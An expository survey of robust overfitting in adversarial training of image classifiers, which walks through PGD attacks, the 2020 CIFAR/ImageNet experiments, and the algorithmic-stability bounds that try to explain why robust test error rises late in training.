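# Stability, Expressivity and Linear-Model Theories of Robust Overfitting

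## What robust overfitting is and what a theory of it must explain

A neural network that classifies images accurately can return the wrong label after pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Adversarial training is one of the strongest known defences against them. At every training step, an attack perturbs each image to raise the network's loss, and the optimizer then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

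In ordinary training, a large network can usually fit its training images perfectly and still improve on new ones, so practitioners train for as long as is practical. In adversarial training, the error on perturbed test images falls at first, then rises partway through, while the error on perturbed training images keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Theorists have since traced it to the non-smooth loss, to the size of network that robustness requires, and to effects they can prove in small solvable models.

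### The min-max problem and the attack

Let $f_\theta$ be a network with weights θ, let $(x_i, y_i)$ be the n training examples, and let ℓ be the loss. Adversarial training looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y_i).$$

The inner maximum is the adversarial loss, the highest loss over all inputs within the perturbation radius ε of the original. The subscript ∞ means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. A common choice for small colour images is ε = 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Some experiments instead limit the Euclidean length (ℓ₂ norm) of the whole change.

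Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large deep network, so training relies on an approximate attack. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the allowed region and repeats the update

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(x^{(k)} + s\cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{(k)}), y)\right),$$

where s is the attack's step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips every pixel back to within ε of its original value. Because of the sign function, each pixel moves by the full s however small its gradient is. The usual recipe is ten steps of 2/255 inside a radius of 8/255. A cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one large step.

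Research on robust overfitting uses two error rates, clean error and robust error. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) defines them for a two-class problem with labels ±1. Clean error is the probability that $\mathrm{sign} f(x) \neq y$. Robust error is the probability that some x′ within ε of x gives $\mathrm{sign} f(x') \neq y$. Robust error is never lower than clean error, because x′ can be x itself. Most published robust errors are measured with PGD, which can miss a perturbation that would have worked, so they understate the true robust error.

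### An exact answer for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier the inner maximum has a closed form. Take $f(x) = w\cdot x$, labels y = ±1, and a loss $\ell(y\,w\cdot x)$ that falls as its argument grows. Add a perturbation r with every $|r_j| \le \varepsilon$. The argument becomes

$$y\,w\cdot(x+r) = y\,w\cdot x + \sum_j y\,w_j r_j .$$

The attack wants this as small as possible, and each term of the sum depends on only one pixel. The smallest value of $y\,w_j r_j$ is $-\varepsilon|w_j|$, which the attack reaches with $r_j = -\varepsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$. Adding up the terms gives

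$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(y\,w\cdot(x+r)\big) = \ell\big(y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights.

So the attack reduces every example's margin by the same amount, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. This reduction can be large even when each pixel barely changes. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.01, then $\|w\|_1$ is about 30.7, and an attack with ε = 8/255 reduces the margin by about 0.96. With only 100 weights of that size, the reduction is about 0.03.

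PGD finds this worst case exactly because the gradient of the loss with respect to x has the sign of −y·w everywhere. Every step therefore pushes a given pixel in the same direction, and with the usual recipe every pixel reaches its limit within eight steps from any starting point. In a deep network the gradient's sign can change along the path, so PGD is no longer guaranteed to find the worst case. The formula also shows that when a weight passes through zero, the attack on that pixel jumps from one end of its range to the other. The stability theories start from this jump.

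Some models with more classes are just as tractable. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) study a three-class linear model with non-negative weights and prove that a worst perturbation lowers every feature present in the true class by ε and raises all others by ε.

### A large gap and a rising test error

The robust generalization gap is robust test error minus robust training error. Robust overfitting is a rise in robust test error during training while robust training error still falls. The two often come together, but either can be large while the other is small or missing. Here is an invented log of two training runs (all figures in percent):

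| Epoch | Run A: train | Run A: test | Run A: gap | Run B: train | Run B: test | Run B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58 | 60 | 2 | 58 | 60 | 2 |
| 100 | 45 | 54 | 9 | 52 | 54 | 2 |
| 150 | 28 | 51 | 23 | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| 200 | 15 | 50 | 35 | 48 | 58 | 10 |

Run A ends with a gap of 35 points but shows no robust overfitting, since its last checkpoint is its best. Run B has overfitted even though its final gap is 10 points, since stopping at epoch 100 would have lowered its test error by 4 points.

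Test error equals training error plus the gap, so test error rises only when the gap widens faster than training error falls. In run A of the table, between epochs 150 and 200, the gap widens by 12 points but training error falls by 13, so test error falls by 1 point. A theorem that the gap can grow with the number of training steps T therefore does not yet explain robust overfitting. A theorem that gives only an upper bound is weaker still, because the gap need not grow even if the bound does.

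The literature uses the term "robust overfitting" loosely. Li and Li use it for the gap between training and test performance. So does the abstract of Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, although the introduction also describes the rise in test error. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), the section on robust overfitting concerns 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. After 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, one such network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, meaning that for almost all of them no perturbation up to size 1 could change the predicted label. It did much worse on test images. This is strong evidence that these networks had enough capacity to fit their training data. It also shows a gap, but not whether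 test error fell first and rose later.

### The 2020 experiment

Rice, Wong and Kolter ran adversarial training well past the point where others had stopped, on four image datasets: SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small images in 10 and 100 classes), and the much larger ImageNet. On the first three they trained with ten-step PGD. The learning rate started at 0.1 for CIFAR and 0.01 for SVHN, and they divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. For ImageNet they continued training a publicly released robust model. The table gives their results for the per-pixel attack, with all errors in percent. "Best" is the epoch with the lowest robust test error, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

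| Dataset | Network | ε | Robust test error, best → final | Clean test error, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | PreActResNet-18 | 8/255 | 39.0 → 45.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 → 51.4 | 13.9 → 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 8/255 | 71.9 → 78.6 | 47.3 → 45.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 62.7 → 85.5 | 37.0 → 50.5 |

The ImageNet row is the least reliable. Its curves are so noisy that the standard deviation is almost 9 points for the final robust error and 14 for the final clean error. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the final robust error is only 0.4. Robust error on CIFAR-10 rose less under the ℓ₂ attack, from 28.4% to 31.1%.

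Choosing the best epoch on the test set could have exaggerated the effect, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and stopped a smaller network where the error on those images was lowest. It reached 46.9% robust test error, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen on the test set, so the low point is real and can be found without the test set.

The experiment also changed how people interpreted earlier results. TRADES, a training method that balances clean accuracy against robustness, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which the field took as a large improvement over plain PGD training. Its public code stopped training one epoch after the first learning-rate drop. When Rice and colleagues ran it to convergence, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best epoch, matched the reported TRADES result.

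*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replicates this pattern in a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD, whose robust test accuracy peaks right after the learning-rate drop at epoch 100 and then declines. In the same experiments, the decline did not appear with a method that replaces the min-max objective with a two-level (bilevel) one, which suggests that training on perturbed images does not always cause it. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that the Muon optimizer gained robust accuracy much faster than stochastic gradient descent in the first 15 epochs, but several of its runs still overfitted late in training.

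Robust overfitting is different from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained with the one-step FGSM attack suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks. Running PGD on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting immediately. Robust overfitting occurs under the same attack used in training, and no measurement on the training images reveals it.

### How the effect changes with the radius

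Wei and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at ε = 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, again with learning-rate drops at epochs 100 and 150. Their curves show robust test accuracy declining late in training, slightly at 2/255 and more at larger radii.

Beyond ε = 8/255, the drop from best to last robust test accuracy shrinks as the radius grows. In Wei and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5% at 8/255, from 38.7% to 34.1% at 12/255, and from 31.3% to 28.1% at 16/255, which are losses of 5.3, 4.6 and 3.2 points. They interpret this as a weakening of robust overfitting, but the loss shrinks partly because there is less accuracy to lose. As a share of the best value, the loss is nearly constant, at about 11%, 12% and 10%. It seems safest to say that the effect grows with ε up to about 8/255 and then stops growing.

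### The facts to be explained

The theories in the following sections have to answer to five findings.

1. There is a large gap even at the best moment. On CIFAR-10 the best checkpoint of Rice and colleagues still misclassified 43.2% of test images under attack, and the later rise added 8.2 points to that. A theory of the gap alone would cover much of the failure, but not the part that gives robust overfitting its name.

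2. Robust test error rises, typically soon after the learning rate first drops. The drop itself is not necessary. On SVHN, where training began at the lower rate of 0.01, the rise came before any drop. Xiao and colleagues kept the rate at 0.01 throughout, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and robust test accuracy still fell, faster at larger ε (they reported no error bars). Rice and colleagues also tried linear, cosine and other gradual schedules, which gave smoother curves that overfitted all the same. What seems to matter is spending a long time at a small enough learning rate, and a theory should say why.

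3. Clean error mostly holds steady or improves meanwhile. On CIFAR-10 the share of test images that the network classified correctly when clean but wrongly under attack grew from 29.3% to 38.0%, as one can work out from the table. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an analysis of individual test images between the best and last checkpoints gives the same picture: images lose their margin of robustness while the network still labels the clean versions correctly. ImageNet is an exception, and so is CIFAR-100 under the ℓ₂ attack, where clean error rose from 37.5% to 39.9%. An account on which the network simply gets worse at recognising new images does not fit the CIFAR-10 result.

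4. The effect depends on ε. It is slight at 2/255, clear at 8/255, and no larger beyond. A bound that only ever grows with ε matches the first part of this pattern and misses the second.

5. More data and larger networks both help, in different ways. Extra unlabelled images largely remove the steady rise, while wider networks lower the best and the final robust error alike and leave a clear distance between them. Any theory that blames excess capacity has to explain why adding capacity makes the final network more robust.

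## How kinks in the adversarial loss weaken stability guarantees

The stability theories start from how much the weights learned in ordinary training depend on any single training example. If swapping one image for another barely changes the weights, the network cannot depend on memorizing that image, so its loss on training images should be close to its loss on new ones. This argument gives a good guarantee for smooth losses, but one step of it fails for the adversarial loss because that loss takes a maximum.

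### Uniform stability and the generalization gap

Write h(θ; z) for the loss of a model with weights θ on an example z = (x, y). In adversarial training h is the adversarial loss. Let A(S) be the weights that a training algorithm A returns from a dataset S. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant s if

$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[h(A(S);z)-h(A(S');z)\big]\le s$$

for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example, and for every point z. The average runs only over the algorithm's own randomness, such as the order in which it draws examples. This is a demanding condition, because it has to hold for the strangest datasets and test points as well as the typical ones.

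The constant s also bounds the expected generalization gap. Draw a training set S = {z₁, …, zₙ} and a fresh example z′ᵢ from the same distribution, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ. Since zᵢ and z′ᵢ are interchangeable, the expected loss of A(S) on zᵢ equals the expected loss of A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on z′ᵢ. The expected test loss is the expected loss of A(S) on z′ᵢ, because A(S) was not trained on z′ᵢ. The training sets of A(S) and A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) differ in one example, so by stability their losses on z′ᵢ differ by at most s. Averaging over i bounds the gap between expected training loss and expected test loss by s.

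The bound concerns the gap in loss, averaged over training sets. The gap in robust error can behave differently.

### Two runs that differ in one example

To bound s for stochastic gradient descent, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, compare two training runs. The runs start from the same weights and draw the same example indices in the same order, but their datasets differ in one example. Let δ_t be the distance between the two sets of weights after t steps. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the change in the weights, then the two final losses on any example differ by at most L·δ_T. The proof then needs a bound on δ_T.

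At each step there are two cases.

- With probability 1/n both runs draw the position where the datasets differ. Their gradients may then point in opposite directions, but each has length at most L, so the distance grows by at most 2αL.
- Otherwise both runs draw the same example. They still take different steps, because they stand at different weights.

The second case happens almost every time, and the proof depends on showing that it does no harm. Suppose the loss is convex and β-smooth. Let u be the difference between the weights of the two runs and g the difference between their gradients. After the step, the squared distance is

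$$\|u-\alpha g\|^2=\|u\|^2-2\alpha\langle g,u\rangle+\alpha^2\|g\|^2 .$$

For a smooth convex loss, ⟨g, u⟩ is at least ‖g‖²/β. The middle term therefore outweighs the last one whenever α ≤ 2/β, and the distance cannot grow. Only the rare first case adds anything, about 2αL/n per step on average. Summing over T steps and multiplying by L gives

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n}.$$

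For n = 50,000, L = 1, α = 0.001 and ten passes over the data (T = 500,000), the bound is 0.02.

Hardt and colleagues have a weaker result for non-convex losses, such as those of deep networks. A smooth step can then increase the distance between the two runs by a factor of up to 1 + αβ. But the runs stay identical until they first draw the example that differs, which usually takes a while, and if the step sizes shrink like c/t they are small by then. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is of order $T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}/n$. This bound relies on smoothness, because as β grows the exponent approaches 1 and the bound approaches T/n, which is uninformative after one pass over the data.

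### How taking a maximum creates a kink

Consider a classifier with a single weight w and the logistic loss ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)). By the closed form for linear classifiers, its adversarial loss is

$$h(w)=\ell(ywx-\varepsilon|w|).$$

The slope of ℓ at zero is −1/2. The slope of h is therefore −(yx + ε)/2 just to the left of w = 0 and −(yx − ε)/2 just to the right, a jump of ε. With yx = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, the slope goes from −0.266 to −0.234.

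The clean loss ℓ(ywx) is smooth, so the jump in slope comes from the maximum over perturbations. At w = 0, the attacker switches between moving x up by ε and moving it down by ε. Each choice gives a smooth curve in w, but the two curves have different slopes where they cross, and the adversarial loss switches from one to the other there. Its slope changes by ε over an arbitrarily short distance, so the adversarial loss is not β-smooth for any β.

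With many weights there is such a kink wherever any single weight passes through zero. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, work out the squared loss in linear regression, which under the per-pixel attack becomes

$$(x\cdot\theta-y)^2+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_1^2+2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1\,|x\cdot\theta-y| .$$

This loss also has a kink wherever x·θ = y, where the model fits a training example exactly. Under the ℓ₂ attack, only that kink and one at θ = 0 remain, so the per-pixel attack makes the loss non-smooth on a much larger set. They expect a similar problem in an overfitted network, because when the training loss is almost zero, the gradient with respect to the input nearly vanishes, so the attack has no preferred direction and its numerical estimate becomes unstable.

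### The step that fails

The adversarial loss is still convex, because a maximum of convex functions is convex, and it is still Lipschitz. But it is no longer smooth, so there is no guarantee that a training step on an example shared by both runs won't move them farther apart.

In the one-weight example, two runs at w = s and w = −s, with s very small, can move apart even when they draw the same training example. Their gradients differ by about ε, so one step changes the distance between them from 2s to about |2s − αε|. With α = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, a distance of 0.0001 grows about thirtyfold, to 0.003. If the loss were smooth, the gradients at two such close points would be nearly equal.

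So the distance can now grow at every step, where before it grew only at one step in n. If nothing limited this growth, δ_T could reach 2αLT, a bound that more data would not improve. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, limit it with the half of the argument that survives. For any convex loss ⟨g, u⟩ is at least zero, even at a kink. Dropping that term from the squared distance leaves, for a shared example,

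$$\delta_{t+1}^2\le\delta_t^2+\alpha^2\|g\|^2\le\delta_t^2+4L^2\alpha^2 .$$

The squared distance grows by a fixed amount per step, so the distance itself grows like the square root of the number of steps. Adding the contribution of the odd example, they obtain an expected distance of at most 4L(α√T + αT/n), and hence

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;4L^2\left(\alpha\sqrt{T}+\frac{\alpha T}{n}\right).$$

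The first term does not depend on n, and the second is the old bound with a larger constant. In the numerical example above, the bound rises from 0.02 to about 2.9, almost entirely because of the first term.

### Is the extra term real?

Bassily and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so the upper bound is tight, at least in the worst case. Their construction has many weights u₁, …, u_D, all starting at zero. Ordinary examples have the loss max{0, u₁ − ν, …, u_D − ν} for a tiny threshold ν. This loss is flat at the origin, so training on ordinary examples alone never changes the weights.

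The other dataset contains one odd example whose loss pushes all the weights up very slightly, just past ν. Once the run has seen this example a single time, the maximum stays active. The next ordinary example pushes u₁ down by α, which leaves u₂ among the largest weights, so the following one pushes u₂ down by α, and so on through the coordinates. Each step is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so after k steps the run is about α√k from the origin, where the run on the first dataset remains.

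The construction needs at least min{T, 1/α²} weights, which is no obstacle for networks with millions of them. But it must also start exactly at the origin, whereas networks start from random weights. Its inventors note that a random initialization would keep the run away from the kinks or let it cross them harmlessly, and they leave lower bounds that hold under randomization as an open problem. The √T term is therefore unavoidable in a guarantee that covers all convex Lipschitz losses, but there is no proof that a typical training run incurs it.

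### From non-smooth losses to adversarial training

The adversarial loss is convex and Lipschitz in the weights whenever the clean loss is, so the upper bound also holds for adversarial training, as Xing and colleagues state. They add a lower bound, showing that for some radius ε > 0 and some differentiable, convex clean loss, the distance between the two runs under adversarial training is of order α√T + αT/n once T exceeds n. Clean training with a smooth convex loss keeps the runs within order αT/n. The clean loss in their construction is smooth, so the extra α√T term comes from the attack. They conclude that adversarial training is less stable than ordinary training, but they prove only that it can be, for a loss they designed and a radius they chose.

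According to the theory, both the gap and the remaining training error shrink like 1/√n if training takes T = n² steps of size α = n^(−3/2). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that means 50,000 passes over the data, compared with the usual 200, at a learning rate of about 0.00000009. Xing and colleagues call this choice impractical and propose adding noise to the weights and inputs instead.

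The analysis also covers imperfect attacks. If the training attack is up to a distance Δ from the true worst case, the bound on the distance between the runs gains a term proportional to Δ·αT, again without a factor of 1/n. This suggests that a less accurate attack makes training less stable, and in the paper's regression simulations the generalization gap was larger whenever the attack had an error.

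### Smoothness recovered by assumption

The kink arises because two perturbations tie and the attacker switches between them. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, study min-max problems in which this cannot happen. They assume that the objective is β-smooth and, in the variable being maximized, μ-strongly concave, meaning that it curves downward at a rate of at least μ in every direction. Such a function has a single peak, which moves only slightly when the weights change slightly. The outer loss is then smooth, with a constant that depends on the ratio κ = β/μ.

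For an algorithm that fully solves the maximization before each weight update, with step sizes c/t, their bound has the same form as the non-convex bound of Hardt and colleagues. The maximization replaces β with β(1 + κ/2), which increases the exponent on T. As μ goes to zero, κ goes to infinity and the bound again degenerates to T/n. They note that the stability argument gives no bound for this algorithm without strong concavity.

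Xiao and colleagues state that the attacker's problem in a deep network does not have this curvature in practice. The common choice of ReLU activations, which output max(0, u), makes a network piecewise linear in its input. On each linear piece, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the image, so it curves upward or not at all, whereas the assumption requires it to curve downward. The linear classifier with logistic loss violates the assumption for the same reason.

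Even with smoother activations, strong concavity can hold only with a small constant once the network fits its data. If the loss were μ-strongly concave over the whole allowed region around an image, the average of the losses at perturbations r and −r would be at most the clean loss minus μ‖r‖²/2. Losses are never negative, so the clean loss must be at least μ‖r‖²/2. When every pixel value of a CIFAR image changes by the maximum ε = 8/255, ‖r‖²/2 is about 1.5, so a clean loss of 0.01 on that image would require μ below 0.007. This limit on μ falls further as the network fits the clean images better.

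Farnia and Ozdaglar also have a different problem in mind. In the generative adversarial networks they consider, two networks train against each other and all examples share the maximizing variable, whereas an attacker picks a separate perturbation for each image. Their bounds favour updating both sides at once over solving the maximization fully. In their experiments, likewise, a large gap between training and test objectives opened after 30,000 iterations with 100 maximization steps per minimization step, but not with one step each. Applied to adversarial training, this would favour a weaker attack, whereas the bound of Xing and colleagues favours a more exact one.

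### Three tests of the √T term

The factor α√T does not contain the perturbation radius ε. Xiao and colleagues make this their main objection, since the bound is the same for ε close to zero, where adversarial training is almost ordinary training and generalizes well, as for ε = 16/255, where it generalizes badly. ε can still enter the bound through L. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, L is at most ‖x‖₂ + ε√d. For a CIFAR image with pixel values around 0.5, ‖x‖₂ is about 28, and ε√d is about 3.5 at ε = 16/255. Going from a negligible attack to this very strong one therefore raises L², and the extra term with it, by about 27%. In the example above, the guarantee jumps from 0.02 to 2.9 as soon as ε is nonzero, whereas the measured effect grows gradually with the radius.

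With varying step sizes, α√T becomes the square root of the sum of the squared step sizes. On the CIFAR schedule of Rice and colleagues, which cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, this square root grows by only about 0.25% between epochs 100 and 200 because the later steps are so small. The companion term grows by about 5%. Yet robust test error rises during these epochs. An upper bound that is already high by epoch 100 is consistent with that rise but doesn't explain its timing. The bound also favors taking smaller steps for longer, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that long training at a small learning rate brings on the overfitting.

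The bound of Bassily and colleagues covers any convex loss with kinks, and kinks are common in ordinary training, without an attacker. The hinge loss of a standard linear classifier has one. ReLU networks have kinks throughout, yet usually generalize well. Xiao and colleagues reply that theorists have shown the clean loss of very wide networks to be nearly smooth in a suitable sense. That may be right, but then the size of the kinks matters as well as their presence.

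The proof loses the size of the gradient's jump at the kink at one point, where the recursion replaces it with 2L, the largest possible difference between any two gradients. In the one-weight example, the jump is ε, about 0.03, while 2L is about 1.06, so near the kink the recursion overstates the squared growth per step more than a thousandfold. Xiao and colleagues keep the actual size of the jump in the recursion, so their bound depends on the radius.

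## A stability bound that grows with the perturbation radius

Xiao and colleagues begin by limiting the size of the jump in the adversarial gradient. Write ℓ(θ; z) for the ordinary loss, and keep h(θ; z) for the adversarial loss. They assume three things about the ordinary loss:

- It changes by at most L times the change in the weights.
- Its gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most L_θ times the change in the weights.
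- The same gradient changes by at most L_z times the change in the input.

L and L_θ are the Lipschitz and smoothness constants from the ordinary stability proofs. L_z is an additional constant that limits how much a training step can change when the pixels of the training image change.

### How far the adversarial gradient can jump

Let z₁ and z₂ be the worst perturbed versions of the same example under weight vectors θ₁ and θ₂. The gradient of h at θ₁ equals the gradient of ℓ at (θ₁, z₁) with z₁ held fixed. Adding and subtracting the gradient of ℓ at (θ₂, z₁) shows that the gradients of h at θ₁ and θ₂ differ by at most L_θ times the distance between the weight vectors, plus L_z times the distance between z₁ and z₂.

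Both z₁ and z₂ lie within ε of z, so they are at most 2ε apart, and the last term is at most 2L_zε. However close the two weight vectors are, the gradients can differ by that much and no more. Xiao and colleagues call a function η-approximately β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the change in the weights, plus a constant η. The adversarial loss satisfies this with β = L_θ and

$$\eta=2L_z\varepsilon .$$

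For the one-weight logistic classifier, the gradient of the ordinary loss near w = 0 is −yx/2, so L_z there is 1/2. The lemma therefore allows a jump of at most ε, which is exactly the size of the jump at the kink.

With many weights, the size of the jump depends on how many change sign at once. In a linear classifier on CIFAR images, one weight passing through zero moves the gradient by ε, about 0.03 at ε = 8/255. If all 3,072 weights pass through zero at once, the gradient moves by ε√d, about 1.7. The constant η has to cover the larger case, even if it never occurs in training.

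### From the jump to a bound on the gap

The two-run argument needs a limit on how far a step on a shared training example can push the runs apart. Let u and g again be the differences between their weights and between their gradients. For a convex loss and a step size α ≤ 1/β, Xiao and colleagues prove that the distance grows by at most αη. If ‖g‖ is no larger than η, this follows from the triangle inequality. If ‖g‖ exceeds η, they show that convexity still pulls the runs together to some extent, with

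$$\langle g,u\rangle\ge\frac{(\|g\|-\eta)^2}{\beta},$$

and that this pull keeps the new distance below ‖u‖ + αη.

Each step then adds at most αη from shared examples and, on average, 2αL/n from the example that differs. Summing over the steps and multiplying by L gives

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;L\left(\eta+\frac{2L}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t .$$

At ε = 0, this is the bound that Hardt and colleagues proved for ordinary training. The attack adds 2LL_zε times the sum of the step sizes. This term is proportional to the radius, as Xiao and colleagues wanted.

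The new bound grows like T, while the bound of Bassily and colleagues for arbitrary kinks grows like √T, so the new bound eventually becomes the larger one. With L = 1 and η = 0.01, it is lower for about the first 160,000 steps. In the previous section's example of 500,000 steps at α = 0.001, the new bound is 5.0 and the older one is 2.9.

For an imperfect attack, ε in the bound becomes ε + Δε, where Δε is the largest distance between the attack's output and the true worst case. Since Δε cannot exceed 2ε, even a very poor attack at most triples the part of the bound that depends on ε. Xiao and colleagues say that weak attacks generalize worse in practice, and they suspect that their assumptions are too coarse to capture the difference.

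For non-convex losses a shared step can also stretch the existing distance by a factor of 1 + αβ, on top of the added αη. If the loss lies between 0 and B and the step sizes shrink at least as fast as 1/(βt), the bound becomes

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\frac{B}{n-1}+\frac{(2L^2+L\eta n)\,T}{\beta(n-1)} .$$

For large n, the bound is close to LηT/β. With L = β = B = 1 and η = 0.01, it exceeds the largest possible loss after about 100 steps. The paper's appendix gives a sharper version for small T that grows more slowly with both T and η.

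If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at a rate of at least γ in every direction, the gap is at most Lη/γ + 2L²/(γn), which does not grow with T. Xiao and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting would disappear for such a loss, although a term of order η would remain. That term can be large. Adding weight decay of 0.0005, the value in their experiments, to a convex loss would give γ = 0.0005, so Lη/γ would be 20 for L = 1 and η = 0.01.

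### The best time to stop

Since a bound on the gap alone cannot account for a rising test error, Xiao and colleagues add a standard bound on the optimization error, which is the distance between the current training loss and the lowest achievable one. For stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size on a convex loss, it is D²/(αT) + L²α, where D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. The sum bounds the excess risk, the amount by which the expected adversarial test loss exceeds the best possible:

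$$\text{excess risk}\;\le\;L\eta\alpha T+\frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n}+\frac{D^2}{\alpha T}+L^2\alpha .$$

Two of the terms grow with T and one shrinks, so the sum is U-shaped. Setting its derivative with respect to T to zero gives α(Lη + 2L²/n) = D²/(αT²), and hence

$$T^*=\frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{L\eta+2L^2/n}} .$$

At T* the bound equals 2D√(Lη + 2L²/n) + L²α.

With illustrative constants L = 1, D = 1, α = 0.01 and n = 50,000 and no attack (η = 0), T* is about 15,800 steps and the bound there is 0.02. With η = 0.01, T* falls to about 1,000 steps and the bound rises to 0.21. Continuing to step 15,800 would raise it to 1.6. On this account, ordinary training also overfits, but too late and too slightly for anyone to notice, whereas in adversarial training the term LηαT soon exceeds the rest of the bound.

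Xiao and colleagues use the same formulas to analyze two common remedies, weight averaging and cyclic learning rates. Averaging the weights over the whole run leaves the bound on the optimization error unchanged and, with a constant step size, halves the bound on the generalization gap. On the CIFAR schedule, with rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 over 100, 50 and 50 epochs, the reduction is about 27%, because most of the weights' movement happens early and stays in the average. A cyclic schedule, in which the learning rate climbs linearly and then falls back to zero, has the same bound as a constant rate with the same mean, so its advantage comes only from needing fewer steps.

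The U-shape is hard to apply to robust overfitting because the convergence theorem behind D²/(αT) + L²α guarantees that error only for at least one of the first T steps, not necessarily the last. The best checkpoint among the first T cannot get worse as T increases, so for that checkpoint the rising half of the curve is an artefact of the bound. Robust overfitting concerns the last checkpoint, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. The sum is valid for the averaged weights, but weight averaging is one of the remedies for robust overfitting.

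### How fast the two runs can separate

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the expected distance between the runs. For some convex, approximately smooth losses and some pair of datasets, this distance is at least of order ηα√T + LαT/n. The table compares this bound with the earlier results, omitting constant factors.

| Convex adversarial loss | Upper bound on distance | Lower bound on distance |
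|---|---|---|
| Smooth | LαT/n | LαT/n |
| Any kinks | Lα√T + LαT/n | α√T + LαT/n |
| Jumps of at most η | ηαT + LαT/n | ηα√T + LαT/n |

Their construction is that of Bassily and colleagues with the loss on ordinary examples multiplied by η. It again needs at least as many weights as steps and a start exactly at the origin. Because it defines h directly instead of deriving it from an attack on some ordinary loss, it does not link η to a radius. It also concerns the weights, whereas the generalization gap depends on the loss, and two runs whose weights end far apart can still have similar losses on new examples. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (June 2026) noted that tight bounds on the generalization error itself are lacking for gradient descent on non-smooth convex losses. In that paper's setting, where training rounds the weights to a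 fixed grid, the generalization error and the uniform stability clearly differ.

The space between √T and T in the last row comes from the proof. Their inequality for ⟨g, u⟩ supports a stronger conclusion than they draw from it. On a shared example the squared distance changes by −2α⟨g, u⟩ + α²‖g‖². When ‖g‖ is at most η, this is at most α²η². When ‖g‖ is larger, the inequality and α ≤ 1/β limit the change to

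$$\alpha^2\|g\|^2-2\alpha^2(\|g\|-\eta)^2 ,$$

which peaks at 2α²η² when ‖g‖ = 2η. So the squared distance grows by at most 2α²η² per shared step, and the expected distance after T steps is at most √2·ηα√T + 2LαT/n. That matches the lower bound up to a constant. With the illustrative constants, the best stopping time moves from 1,000 steps to about 9,400, and the bound at that point drops from 0.21 to 0.04.

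The bound is also loose at the start of training, because the recursion adds αη from the first step even though two runs stay identical until they draw the example that differs. After 1,000 steps with n = 50,000, only 2% of such pairs have drawn it. The early stopping time in the worked example therefore depends heavily on growth that cannot yet have happened. With both corrections, the gap still grows with η, at least in the worst case, but the predicted stopping time no longer holds.

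### The fixed-rate experiments

To match the theory, Xiao and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks at a constant learning rate of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with ε = 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on the 255-step scale. They used PGD with a step size of ε/4 on the CIFAR datasets and ε/8 on SVHN. While robust test accuracy fell, the robust generalization gap was larger than the robust training error. They compare this result with the dominance of LηαT at large T.

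They also compare the shape of the decline with the two rates in their theory, and judge it close to εT at ε = 2 and closer to ε√T at larger radii. They report no fitted exponents and list the change of rate as an open question.

The comparison is weak evidence for the bound. The rates describe the distance between two runs or an upper limit on the gap in loss, but the curves show accuracy. Accuracy also cannot fall indefinitely, so a fast decline will level off and look like √T, while a slow one will look like a straight line, whatever the cause. For convex losses, the sharper argument rules out growth proportional to ηT, so a truly linear decline would have to come from the network's non-convexity.

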